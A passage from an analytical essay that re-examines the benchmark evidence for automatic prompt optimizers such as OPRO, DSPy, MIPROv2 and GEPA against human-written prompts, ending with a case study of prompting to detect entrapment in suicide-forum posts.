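| Revisions for the new target model | None | Up to 200 rounds |

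### Eight points on one model, four on another

Yang and colleagues used two target models from Google, both now long out of date. PaLM 2-L had been pre-trained to continue text but not tuned to follow instructions, so they placed each phrase at the start of its answer. For text-bison, which was instruction-tuned, they placed the phrases before or after the question. The table gives the models' test accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent.

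| Source of the instruction | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| APE's phrase | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| OPRO with GPT-4 as optimizer model | 74.5 | 62.7 |
| OPRO with GPT-3.5 as optimizer model | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| OPRO with instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L as optimizer model | 80.2 | 64.4 |
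| OPRO with the target model as its own optimizer model | 79.9 | 68.5 |

On PaLM 2-L, every version of OPRO beat the human-written phrase, the best by 8.4 points. On text-bison, the best version led by 4.1 points, one tied and one fell below the phrase. GPT-4 was the worst optimizer model for both targets, so a more capable optimizer model doesn't always help.

These scores favour OPRO because Yang and colleagues list, for each pair of models, the instruction with the highest test accuracy, which means they used the test set to choose the prompt. With 1,319 questions, one score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points. If they tested twenty equally good instructions, the top score would be about 2 points too high, or somewhat less because all the instructions are tested on the same questions. That error hardly matters for the 8-point lead on PaLM 2-L, but it could account for half of the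 lead on text-bison. *ORPP* and *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) avoid the problem when they run OPRO by choosing the instruction by its score on the search examples and running only that one on the test set.

The text-bison comparison also mixes the effect of wording with the effect of position. The winning instruction, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", is almost the same as the human phrase, but it came after the question, whereas the results table shows the human phrase only before it. Some of the 4.1 points may come from the position, which anyone could have tried with the old wording in one more test.

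### Where the fifty points come from

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, with up to 250 examples each. For each task, OPRO started with no instruction and searched using 20% of the examples, and the other 80% served as the test set. Yang and colleagues report that OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison.

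Those counts include the examples OPRO used for its search. On the test examples alone, the counts fall to 17 and 10. OPRO still does clearly better on PaLM 2-L, where its average test accuracy over the 23 tasks is 73.2%, against 58.2% for the phrase.

But the phrase helped PaLM 2-L only a little on these tasks. The model averaged 54.9% with no instruction, and it did better without the phrase on 11 of the 23 tasks.

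| Task (PaLM 2-L, test examples) | No instruction | "Let's think step by step." | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 22.5% | 4.5% | 54.5% |
| Recommending a similar film | 83.0% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| Choosing the funniest edit of a name | 76.5% | 55.0% | 88.0% |
| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | 23.5% | 61.5% | 16.5% |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 54.9% | 58.2% | 73.2% |

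The abstract's "up to 50%" doesn't name a task, but the figure matches the gap on word sorting with PaLM 2-L. Over all examples, OPRO's instruction scored 54.4% and "Let's think step by step" scored 4.0%. The model scored 22.0% with no instruction, so more than a third of the 50-point gap comes from the phrase lowering accuracy. OPRO's instruction was "Alphabetical order of given words:", and anyone asked to write a prompt for sorting words would probably have written something similar on the first try.

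The gap is even larger for text-bison on a task of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. OPRO's instruction scored 72.0% and "Let's think step by step" scored 5.6%, but the model scored 65.2% with no instruction.

OPRO's 15-point lead on PaLM 2-L would have been smaller if a person had used the same search examples only to decide, for each task, whether to include "Let's think step by step". That takes about 100 rollouts per task, while OPRO could use up to 80,000. Based on the published scores, this choice would have raised the average for the human-written prompt from 58.2% to about 63%, closing nearly a third of the gap. The rest of the lead may come from task-specific instructions, but the comparison included none written by people.

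OPRO could have included "Let's think step by step" among its starting prompts. In the object-tracking task, its final prompt was a statement that Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude the black one and Dave the green one, and that all are happy with their new balls. A person reading it would have noticed that it isn't an instruction. It scored 45 points below the phrase on the test set and 26 points below it on the search examples, so OPRO would have ranked the phrase higher if someone had put it on the starting list. On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, Yang and colleagues tried the phrase as a seed prompt, and that search stayed ahead of searches with weaker seeds throughout.

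### Overfitting

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OPRO overfits. On BIG-Bench Hard, its accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the search examples than on the test examples.

"Large Language Models as Optimizers" argues that overfitting does little harm if all candidate prompts overfit to a similar extent, because the prompt with the best search score will still be among the best on new examples. To check, the researchers divided the data for two optimization settings into equal training, validation and test sets and measured validation accuracy every three steps. Because the training and validation curves rose and fell together, they decided not to use a validation set, though they suggest using more training examples or stopping earlier to reduce overfitting.

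The check supports choosing an instruction by its training score, but it doesn't justify including training examples in the reported accuracy, as the counts of 19 and 15 tasks do. On PaLM 2-L, OPRO's average lead over the phrase was 20 points on the search examples and 15 on the test examples, a drop of about a quarter. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found a somewhat larger proportional drop in 17 later optimizer runs that had changed their seed prompt, from an average gain of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning to 5.2 on the test set.

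### Phrases that change models

The results for APE's phrase show how much accuracy a prompt can lose when it is used with another model. APE had selected the phrase for InstructGPT, where it beat "Let's think step by step" by 2.3 points on GSM8K. On PaLM 2-L it scored 13 points lower than "Let's think step by step" and slightly lower than "Let's solve the problem". On text-bison it beat "Let's think step by step" by 1.2 points.

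The PaLM 2-L results alone don't show that people write much better prompts than optimizers do, because nobody had optimized APE's phrase for PaLM 2-L. The human phrase had the same disadvantage in the comparison with OPRO. A prompt borrowed from another model is a weak baseline, whether a person or an optimizer wrote it.

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, give APE's score on the same model and benchmark as 77.9% instead of 58.8%. They may have run APE's search again for PaLM 2-L, or they may have inserted the phrase differently. If they repeated the search, much of the 19-point difference could come from selecting a phrase on the model that will use it. Their own optimizer, Promptbreeder, reached 83.9% with the one-word prompt "SOLUTION".

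OPRO's phrases also did well only in some settings. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" beat the human phrase by about 9 points on two other mathematics datasets with the same PaLM 2-L. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) tested it on high-school physics and chemistry questions with three models. Three of OPRO's designers worked on that paper, so the team had no obvious reason to put the phrase at a disadvantage.

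On an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L, the two phrases scored about the same in physics, 65.7% for OPRO's and 65.0% for the human one, and neither did better than no phrase. On GPT-4, OPRO's phrase scored 74.4% in physics and the human phrase 82.9%. Both the subject and the model had changed, so these results don't isolate the effect of either, but OPRO's phrase no longer had the advantage it had shown on GSM8K.

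One reason for such reversals is that small changes in wording can have large effects. Yang and colleagues found that with PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. These differences, measured on 1,319 questions, are far too large to be noise.

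As with APE's instructions, a writer couldn't have predicted these differences from what the phrases mean, and only OPRO could score its drafts on the target model. Several of OPRO's best phrases, such as "Break this down." at 79.9%, took no special skill to write. A person with an afternoon and 260 labelled questions might have found one of them, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Worked examples as the human prompt

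A prompt writer can also include worked examples, which improve arithmetic results more than a short phrase does. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase does worse than carefully written examples. On InstructGPT, eight worked examples scored 48.7% on GSM8K, 8 points more than the phrase. Adding the phrase to the examples raised the score to 51.5%.

The worked examples added 8 points, about as many as OPRO later gained over the phrase on PaLM 2-L. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that OPRO's best instructions "match" prompts with worked examples on PaLM 2-L. Their results tables for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard don't include such prompts, so readers can't see how close the match is. If the match holds, OPRO equaled a good human prompt with a much shorter one, which also costs less to run. That is useful, but a smaller claim than beating human-designed prompts by 8 or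 50 points.

In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) tested OPRO on five smaller models. For each model, they compared three prompts on GSM8K: "Let's think step by step", the same phrase with two worked examples, and the instruction that OPRO found. They took the examples at random from the training set, so the second prompt required almost no writing. OPRO ran for 100 steps, with up to 800 candidates, and each model served as its own optimizer.

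| Target model | Phrase alone | Phrase and two worked examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO won on the smallest LLaMA model and on Gemini-Pro, the most capable of the five. On the other three, it did worse than "Let's think step by step" alone. Its best instruction for both the 7b and 70b models was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with word problems. That instruction beat the prompt with worked examples by 5 points on the 7b model but lost to it by 21 points on the 70b model.

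Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimize their own prompts well. Their results fit that explanation for most of the models, but not for the smallest, where OPRO won. The experiment doesn't show that OPRO would also fail if a stronger model wrote the prompts for these targets. As with object tracking, including the human phrase among the starting instructions would probably have prevented the worst losses. On LLaMA-2-70b, the phrase scored 11 points higher than OPRO's choice, a gap large enough to show up on 260 training questions.

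They also tried to measure how much computation each method used. On Gemini-Pro, OPRO took 21 hours of computing time, compared with 4 for the phrase and 5 for the prompt with worked examples. They report about 96,000 input tokens for OPRO, but this can hardly include the scoring. At around fifty words per question, testing eight candidates on 260 questions would use more than that in a single step. The search therefore probably used many more tokens than they report. None of these figures include the time people spent writing.

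In a last experiment on LLaMA-2-13b, Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of the request in the meta-prompt. One followed the original, human-written design, and the other three were ChatGPT rewrites of it. The accuracy of OPRO's best instruction ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%, and was highest with the original design. On this model, the wording of the request affected accuracy more than the choice between OPRO and the human phrase.

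## DSPy, GEPA and the starting prompts they improve on

APE and OPRO search for one instruction to use in one kind of model call. Many applications make several calls per input. For example, one call writes a search query, another summarizes the results and another answers the question. Each call needs its own prompt, and often only the final answer has a label. DSPy's optimizers work on such programs and can add demonstrations as well as rewrite instructions. Papers on these optimizers often report large gains, but mostly over starting prompts that nobody had tried to make good.

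### How DSPy builds a prompt

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) designed DSPy to reduce or remove the role of hand-written prompts. A developer declares each step of a task as a signature, which names the step's inputs and outputs. The signature for answering questions is "question -> answer", and the online shop's could be "email -> department". DSPy expands these names into a basic instruction.

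A module determines how the model carries out the signature. With Predict, the model gives the output directly, while with ChainOfThought it reasons first. The developer combines modules into a program with ordinary Python code. An optimizer then fills in the demonstrations, the instructions or both.

### Bootstrapped demonstrations

The shop's labelled emails show the right department but not the reasoning that leads to it, which a ChainOfThought demonstration should include. DSPy's simplest optimizers get the reasoning from a model, a method called bootstrapping. With random search added, it works as follows:

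1. The optimizer runs the program on training inputs. It can also run a stronger "teacher" program instead.
2. It keeps the runs whose final output passes the metric, and records what went into and came out of each module.
3. It turns these records into demonstrations and assembles several different sets of them.
4. It scores the program with each set on the validation examples and keeps the best set.

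The metric usually scores only the final output, so the optimizer can keep a demonstration with faulty reasoning if its answer is right. Khattab and colleagues tried 10 to 20 sets of demonstrations on 150 to 300 validation examples each. This took 1,500 to 6,000 rollouts and finished in minutes.

### The expert-created demonstrations

According to the abstract of *DSPy*, DSPy programs beat those with expert-created demonstrations by up to 5–46% with GPT-3.5 and up to 16–40% with Llama-2-13b-chat, a small open model. The main text doesn't identify the results compared in these ranges. The paper's tables include two sets of human demonstrations, and neither came from an expert working on the same models and data as the optimizer.

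The first set comes from GSM8K, which includes a human-written solution to each word problem. Khattab and colleagues drew eight problems at random from 200 training examples, put their solutions in the prompt and averaged the scores over several draws. The solutions date from 2021, before GPT-3.5 existed, so their writers couldn't have tested them on it. Nobody revised them or used the validation examples to choose the best set of eight. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the same ChainOfThought program with different demonstrations.

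| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5, validation | GPT-3.5, test | Llama-2-13b, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | – | 26.7 |
| Eight problems with answers only | 63.0 | – | 27.3 |
| Eight problems with human solutions | 78.6 | 72.4 | 34.3 |
| Best bootstrapped set | 80.3 | 72.9 | 43.3 |
| Several bootstrapped programs combined | 88.3 | 81.6 | 43.7 |

On the GPT-3.5 test, scores with bootstrapped and human demonstrations differed by half a point, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. This supports the researchers' hypothesis that DSPy can replace hand-written prompts without losing quality. But the optimizer chose the best of 10 to 20 sets of demonstrations, while the human solutions were drawn at random. DSPy accepts human solutions as training data, so the same random search could have been run on them to equalize the selection, but the results include no such run.

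The combined programs scored 9 points higher than the human solutions on the test, but they pool the answers of several programs, and the researchers didn't do the same with the human demonstrations. On Llama-2, bootstrapping led by 9 points on the validation examples. It had selected its winner on those same examples, so part of that lead is luck, and the table has no test score to show how much.

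The second set of human-written demonstrations was for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The program was ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. Khattab and colleagues took the demonstrations from the paper that introduced ReAct and adapted them slightly to their search tool. The main text doesn't state how many there were or mention revising them based on scores.

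With GPT-3.5, the human demonstrations scored 33% on 300 questions, one round of bootstrapping scored 31%, and a second round, with the first optimized program as the teacher, scored 39%. With Llama-2, the scores were 28%, 25% and 40%. The second round's lead over the human demonstrations was 6 points on GPT-3.5, or about one and a half standard errors, and 12 points on Llama-2, or about three. The Llama-2 result is the paper's clearest improvement over human demonstrations within a single program, but it took two rounds of search, and the human demonstrations had been written for other models.

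Gaps are wider between programs with different steps. A custom search program with bootstrapped demonstrations scored 49% with GPT-3.5, 16 points more than ReAct with human demonstrations. Part of that gap may come from the program's steps, which a person designed.

### MIPROv2

Bootstrapping leaves the instructions unchanged. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced MIPRO to optimize instructions and demonstrations together. Its successor, MIPROv2, takes the same approach.

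It first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. An optimizer model then writes several instructions per module, based on a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the demonstrations. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations, a single module has 324 combinations, and a program with two modules has about 105,000, far too many to test.

MIPRO therefore uses Bayesian search. It scores a combination on a small batch of examples, updates a statistical model of which choices tend to go with high scores, and uses that model to choose the next combination. At intervals, it takes the combination with the highest average score and tests it on the full set of examples. At the end, it returns the best of the fully tested combinations.

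Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested instructions and demonstrations separately, so their results show how much each contributed. The target model was Llama-3-8B, and GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions in most experiments. The table gives test scores averaged over five runs. Bootstrapping with random search produced the demonstrations-only results, and versions of MIPRO produced the others.

| Task | Unoptimized | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both |
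|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with special answer formats | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 33.7 | 39.3 | 57.3 | 59.9 |

On average, demonstrations alone added almost 24 points and instructions alone fewer than 6. Much of the difference comes from the heart disease task and one flower-sorting task, where demonstrations added more than 50 points each. Still, comparing an optimized prompt that has demonstrations with a human prompt that has none mostly tests the demonstrations.

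New instructions helped more than demonstrations on the version of HotpotQA where the required format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. The researchers had written the formatting rules into the seed prompt. They acknowledge that their optimizers have little ability to work out the rules of a complex task without a handwritten seed.

The study compared its optimizers with one another and with each task's unoptimized starting program. In one starting program, which sorted irises, the researchers had accidentally misspelled the name of a species, and they kept the misspelled version as a separate task. Without optimization, the program scored 32% with the misspelling and 41% with the correct spelling. Optimizing the instruction raised the misspelled version's score to 57%. Part of an optimizer's gain over its starting program can therefore come from repairing a mistake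 that a person would fix by proofreading.

### GEPA

MIPRO writes its instructions first and then searches among them. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) revises its prompts in response to errors, more as a person would. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. GEPA runs the seed prompt on every validation example and records each score.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs the program on three training examples. It collects the execution traces, which record each module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the scores and written feedback on the result.
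3. An optimizer model reads all this and rewrites the prompt of one module.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples. If the score improves, it tests the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. When it has used up its rollouts, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The feedback depends on the task. For code, it can be a compiler's error message. For HotpotQA, it lists the relevant documents the search has not yet found. A person has to write both the metric and the function that produces this feedback.

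An optimizer that always revises its best prompt can get stuck, because further changes to that prompt may not help. GEPA avoids this with Pareto selection. It finds the highest-scoring prompts for each validation example and discards any that another prompt outperforms across the examples. It then picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. For the shop, a prompt with a mediocre average score would stay in the pool if it were the only one to sort some unusual returns correctly. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA with Pareto selection gained 12.4 points over the seed prompts, compared with 6.1 points when it always revised the best prompt.

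One of GEPA's seed prompts is for the step where a HotpotQA program writes its second search query: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It only restates the signature as a sentence and doesn't mention that an earlier search has taken place.

The optimized prompt is several hundred words long. It instructs the model to write a new query that finds documents the first search missed, and to "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." In one of its examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region's population. A person who knew the purpose of the step could have written the main instruction before seeing any data, though perhaps not the examples.

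The table gives test scores with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues capped GEPA's rollouts at the number MIPROv2 had used on each benchmark, and their rollout totals were within about 10% of each other.

| Benchmark | Seed prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (obeying rules about the output) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
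| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details private) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average scores were 53.0 for the seed prompts, 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 65.2 for GEPA. The gains on HotpotQA are far too large to be due to chance. AIME-2025 has only 30 distinct questions, too few to establish a gain of 5 points.

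GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it made 21 to 92 calls to the optimizer model per benchmark, so it wrote at most a few dozen drafts for most tasks. It made 69 calls for HotpotQA, and a person spending 15 minutes on each draft could write that many in about 17 hours. The GEPA runs on all six benchmarks cost $86, which would pay for less than an hour and a half of an expert's time at $60 an hour.

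### Seeds, rival optimizers and experts

Agrawal and colleagues' results support the claims that GEPA improves on its seed prompts and that it does better on average than several other optimizers with a similar number of rollouts. They don't show whether GEPA beats an expert, because it was compared with the program's original prompts and with other optimizers, but not with a prompt that a person had tuned.

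Improving on a seed prompt, beating another optimizer and beating an expert's prompt are easy to confuse, but an optimizer can do the first two without the third. Suppose a seed prompt scores 50%, one optimizer reaches 60%, another reaches 65% and an expert's prompt scores 70%. The second optimizer has gained 15 points over the seed prompt and beaten the first, but the expert's prompt still scores 5 points higher.

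GEPA's search on PUPA suggests that much of the gain over a seed prompt could disappear if the comparison were with even a quick human draft. The seed prompt is an instruction to write a request that preserves the user's privacy, with no explanation of how to do so. One early rewrite included an instruction to generalize or leave out names, dates, locations and web addresses, and the score during the search rose from 82.3 to 91.0. Later versions added much more detail and reached about 94.7. Someone asked to write a privacy prompt would probably have mentioned names and dates on the first try.

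The HotpotQA gain may also depend partly on the answer format. Both earlier DSPy papers scored HotpotQA by exact match, so a full sentence counts as wrong when the reference answer is just a name. GEPA's prompt for the answering step includes instructions to give a nickname alone, or only "yes" or "no". If Agrawal and colleagues also used exact match, a developer who knew the metric could have obtained some of the gain by adding one line to the prompt.

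The same prompt includes three questions with their correct answers, so GEPA's instructions can contain demonstrations too. MIPROv2's results separate the effects of instructions and demonstrations more clearly. With GPT-4.1 Mini on HotpotQA, its new instructions scored 38%, the same as the seed prompt, and optimizing demonstrations as well raised the score to 58%. On PUPA, new instructions alone scored 92%, but optimizing both scored only 83%. Averaged over the six benchmarks, new instructions added 4.1 points and including demonstrations added another 1.5, a much smaller share of the total gain than in the earlier experiments with Llama-3-8B.

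### Two papers on manual prompts

*Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) compares DSPy with manual prompts on five practical tasks. It includes the full manual prompt for one of them, which is to detect jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules).

The prompt lists seven principles, such as refusing to help with illegal activities, and contains no demonstrations. The model has to classify each message and also answer it if it isn't a jailbreak. The prompt doesn't define a jailbreak, and its instruction to classify sensitive topics as jailbreaks makes false alarms more likely. The researchers call the prompt well designed, but don't name its author or describe any revisions or labelled data used to write it. DSPy's optimizer had 50 training examples and 60 validation examples.

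The results table lists an accuracy of 59% for the manual prompt and 93% for the optimized program. The 59% figure must be wrong. The manual prompt caught every jailbreak, so its only errors were false alarms, and its accuracy can't have been lower than its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct), which was 72.4%. Only 46 of the 50 test messages got an answer. The precision is consistent with 21 correct alarms and 8 false ones, which would make the accuracy 83%, or 76% if the unanswered messages count as errors.

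The optimized program's figures are consistent with 3 false alarms in 44 answers, so its lead may be about 10 points instead of 34. Not all of that lead came from optimization, since an unoptimized DSPy program that took a majority vote over several answers reached 90%. A content filter kept blocking the optimizer's requests, so it changed only the demonstrations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the optimizer can write a better instruction.

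In the other four tasks, Lemos and colleagues compared prompts before and after optimization. The table gives percentage accuracy with models from the GPT-4o family.

| Task | Before | After | What the optimizer changed | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting faulty code, detailed prompt | 64.0 | 82.0 | Demonstrations | Not given |
| Detecting faulty code, basic prompt | 37.3 | 74.0 | Instruction | Not given |
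| Writing code | 87.5 | 90.0 | Instruction | 50 |
| Choosing which agent should speak next | 85.7 | 90.5 | Instruction | 21 |
| Finding contradictions in prompts | 46.2 | 64.0 | Instruction, after a human rewrite | 13 |

The study's best evidence that the optimizer improved a prompt's wording comes from the results on faulty code. Without demonstrations, the detailed prompt scored 10 points less than the optimizer's version of the basic prompt, even though the detailed prompt asked about particular kinds of mistakes and had the model reason first. With demonstrations, the detailed prompt did better than the optimized basic prompt. Lemos and colleagues don't say who wrote the detailed prompt or whether anyone revised it.

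The gain in choosing agents is one more correct conversation out of 21. The optimizer also worked with a tip and a constraint that the researchers wrote for that task.

The abstract reports that the score for finding contradictions rose from 46.2% to 64.0%. The developers had already tried several wordings of the original prompt on a sample of examples, though they don't say how many. They then replaced it with a shorter instruction, which scored 56.3% after optimization. After looking at the test errors, they rewrote the instruction to name three types of contradiction. This version scored 53.8% before optimization and 64.0% after, so the human rewrite accounted for more than 7 of the roughly 18 points gained.

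Adding demonstrations brought no further improvement. The researchers then wrote detailed constraints for the optimizer, and accuracy rose to 76.9%. That accuracy was measured on 13 examples, so a single answer changes it by 7.7 points, and the researchers had already used those examples to improve the prompt. If anything, the experiment suggests that a person who can read the errors makes the optimizer more effective.

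Ruksana, Kurra and Baradwaj (2026) report in *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy-Based Declarative Learning* that DSPy improved on manual prompts by about 32% on HotpotQA, 45% on GSM8K and 38% on summarization, with models including GPT-4-Turbo. They don't print the manual prompts or say how many demonstrations the prompts contained, who wrote them, how often anyone revised them or what data the writers had. They also don't separate the effect of demonstrations from the effect of wording.

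The paper's only table of results covers three questions about customer service, such as whether customers are happy with it, and DSPy led on these by 8.5 to 10.6 points. For the named benchmarks, the paper reports improvements but not the scores behind them.

The 45% gain on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with a competent manual prompt, at least for GPT-4-Turbo. A score can rise by 45% only if it starts below 69%, since 69 × 1.45 is about 100. Khattab and colleagues cite 92% for the original GPT-4 on the same benchmark. Ruksana and colleagues also describe DSPy's bootstrap optimizer as restructuring prompts by predefined rules, when it collects demonstrations from successful runs. Without the prompts and scores, their results are very weak evidence that DSPy beats a skilled writer.

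### When the model changes

Khattab and colleagues' case for automation would hold even if an optimizer only matched an expert, because it would still save labour each time the developer changed the system. They describe writing prompts by trial and error as "conceptually akin to hand-tuning the weights for a classifier". A prompt tuned this way may fail when the developer changes the model, the data or another step of the program, and then the work has to start again. With DSPy, the developer keeps the program, the examples and the metric, and reruns the optimizer.

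The GSM8K experiments offer some support for this. Replacing answer-only examples with human-written solutions raised GPT-3.5's score by 16 points but Llama-2's by only 7. Bootstrapping again for Llama-2 added another 9 points on the validation examples, though part of that gain was luck.

Agrawal and colleagues tested more directly what re-optimization adds by moving the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini unchanged. The transferred prompts scored an average of 9.0 points above the seed prompts, compared with 12.2 when GEPA optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Re-optimizing therefore added about 3 points on average, though on HoVer the transferred prompts did better. The experiment didn't include a hand-tuned prompt, so it doesn't show how much accuracy one would lose in the same move, or how long a person would need to recover it.

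## Twenty hours of expert work against DSPy

Papers that compare DSPy with human prompts rarely describe how the people worked. A case study in Schulhoff and colleagues' survey does so step by step. An experienced prompt engineer spent about 20 hours on one classification task. DSPy then worked from the same labelled examples, and its prompt did better on the test set. Unlike the annotators whose instructions APE beat, the engineer could run his drafts, see their scores, read the errors and revise.

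### The task and the engineer

The task was to detect entrapment in posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum that offers peer support to people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment means wanting to escape an unbearable situation while believing that every way out is blocked, and it is an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts for it, with an agreement of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The engineer received 121 of these posts, with their labels, for development, and the other 100 formed the test set.

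The engineer was Sander Schulhoff, the survey's lead author, who had written a widely used guide to prompting. He was not an expert in suicide research and received only a brief spoken and written explanation of the subject. His colleagues considered this realistic, since developers often have little more than a task description and some data. He doesn't seem to have been biased towards DSPy, since he recalled in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The Ultimate Guide to Prompting*, that before this project he had expected prompt writing to remain human work for quite a while.

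He scored his prompts by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment) and recall (the share of entrapment posts that the prompt flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. It gives no credit for correctly leaving a post unflagged.

### From 0.40 to 0.53

Schulhoff and colleagues count 47 development steps. The first ten went into exploring the data and getting the model to return a label. The engineer asked GPT-4 Turbo what entrapment meant, and the reply didn't match the description he had been given. He put that description, a list of ten feelings such as hopelessness and being trapped, into all his later prompts. When he asked for a label, the model often responded with mental health advice instead. He tried moving the instructions, renaming the labels and adding demonstrations, and finally switched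 to another version of the model, GPT-4-32K, which gave one-word answers.

His first working prompt contained the description, the post and a yes-or-no question. It caught every entrapment post in the development set, but three out of four flags were false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40. Adding the first ten labelled posts as demonstrations raised F1 to 0.45.

He then looked at the twelfth post, which the prompt had flagged as entrapment but the coders had not. Its author faced eviction and debt, and the model's explanation was that these circumstances implied a feeling of being trapped. The engineer concluded that the model was reading too much into the posts, and changed the prompt to count only explicit statements of feeling trapped. He also pasted in an email from a professor about the goals of the project, and included the twelfth post as an example of how not to reason. F1 fell to 0.36 because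 the new prompt missed two-thirds of the entrapment posts.

The best prompt came from extending that idea to ten posts. The engineer had the model label each post and explain its choice. If the label was wrong, he gave it the correct label and asked it to explain that label instead. With these ten explanations as demonstrations, F1 reached 0.53.

The table gives his scores on the development posts. He usually left out the ones he had used as demonstrations, so the rows don't all cover the same posts.

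| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Description, email, explicitness rule and one corrected post | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| The same without the email | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Description, email and rule, no demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| **The same with ten explained posts (best)** | **0.38** | **0.86** | **0.53** |
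| The same with twenty explained posts | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The best prompt caught most people in distress but raised many false alarms. At one point, the survey swaps its precision and recall, giving them as 0.86 and 0.38. The swap doesn't change F1, but the swapped figures would describe a prompt that raises few false alarms and misses most people in distress.

None of the ten variations he tried after that did better. In the workshop talk *Prompt Engineering & AI Red Teaming*, Schulhoff (2025) put the plateau at about 10 hours, so roughly half of his working time did not improve the score.

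### The email that he pasted in twice

The best prompt contained the professor's email twice because the engineer had duplicated it by accident. Removing the extra copy lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.45, as did replacing the names in the email with random ones. Three copies of the email, the description and the explicitness rule gave 0.47, and removing the email altogether gave 0.39.

Schulhoff and colleagues consider the duplicate essential to the result but can't explain why, and they cite it as evidence that prompting is still a "black art". In the workshop, Schulhoff suggested that the rest of the prompt had come to depend on the particular names in the email, but he hadn't tested this.

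Part of the effect may be luck. The engineer's log gives exact results for one later run, and they fit only one set of counts. Of 97 posts, 21 showed entrapment, and the prompt found 18 of these and raised 45 false alarms. If the other runs had a similar number of entrapment posts, the fall in recall from 0.86 to 0.73 after the duplicate was removed means that the prompt missed about three more of them. F1 could also change by up to 0.04 when the engineer reran the same prompt, even with the randomness settings at zero.

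The 0.53 was also the highest of the 18 scores plotted in the survey for the development posts, so luck probably inflated it. Later versions would then tend to score lower even if the changes made no difference. This could explain some of the loss from removing the duplicate, and why all ten later variations scored lower. It is less likely to explain the full 14-point drop from removing the email altogether, because the email contained useful background about the task.

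Replies without a readable label also made the scores less reliable. With twenty explained posts, about 11% of replies lacked one. When the engineer added a second prompt to extract the missing labels, accuracy rose slightly but F1 didn't improve, because many of those replies were wrong. With the best prompt, the same step lowered F1 to 0.49.

He also tried counting unreadable replies as negative, and F1 fell to 0.42 as precision dropped from 0.38 to 0.28. That rule can't add false positives, so something else must have differed between the two runs. A gap of several points between two of his prompts is therefore weak evidence that one was better.

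### A rule that the researchers later rejected

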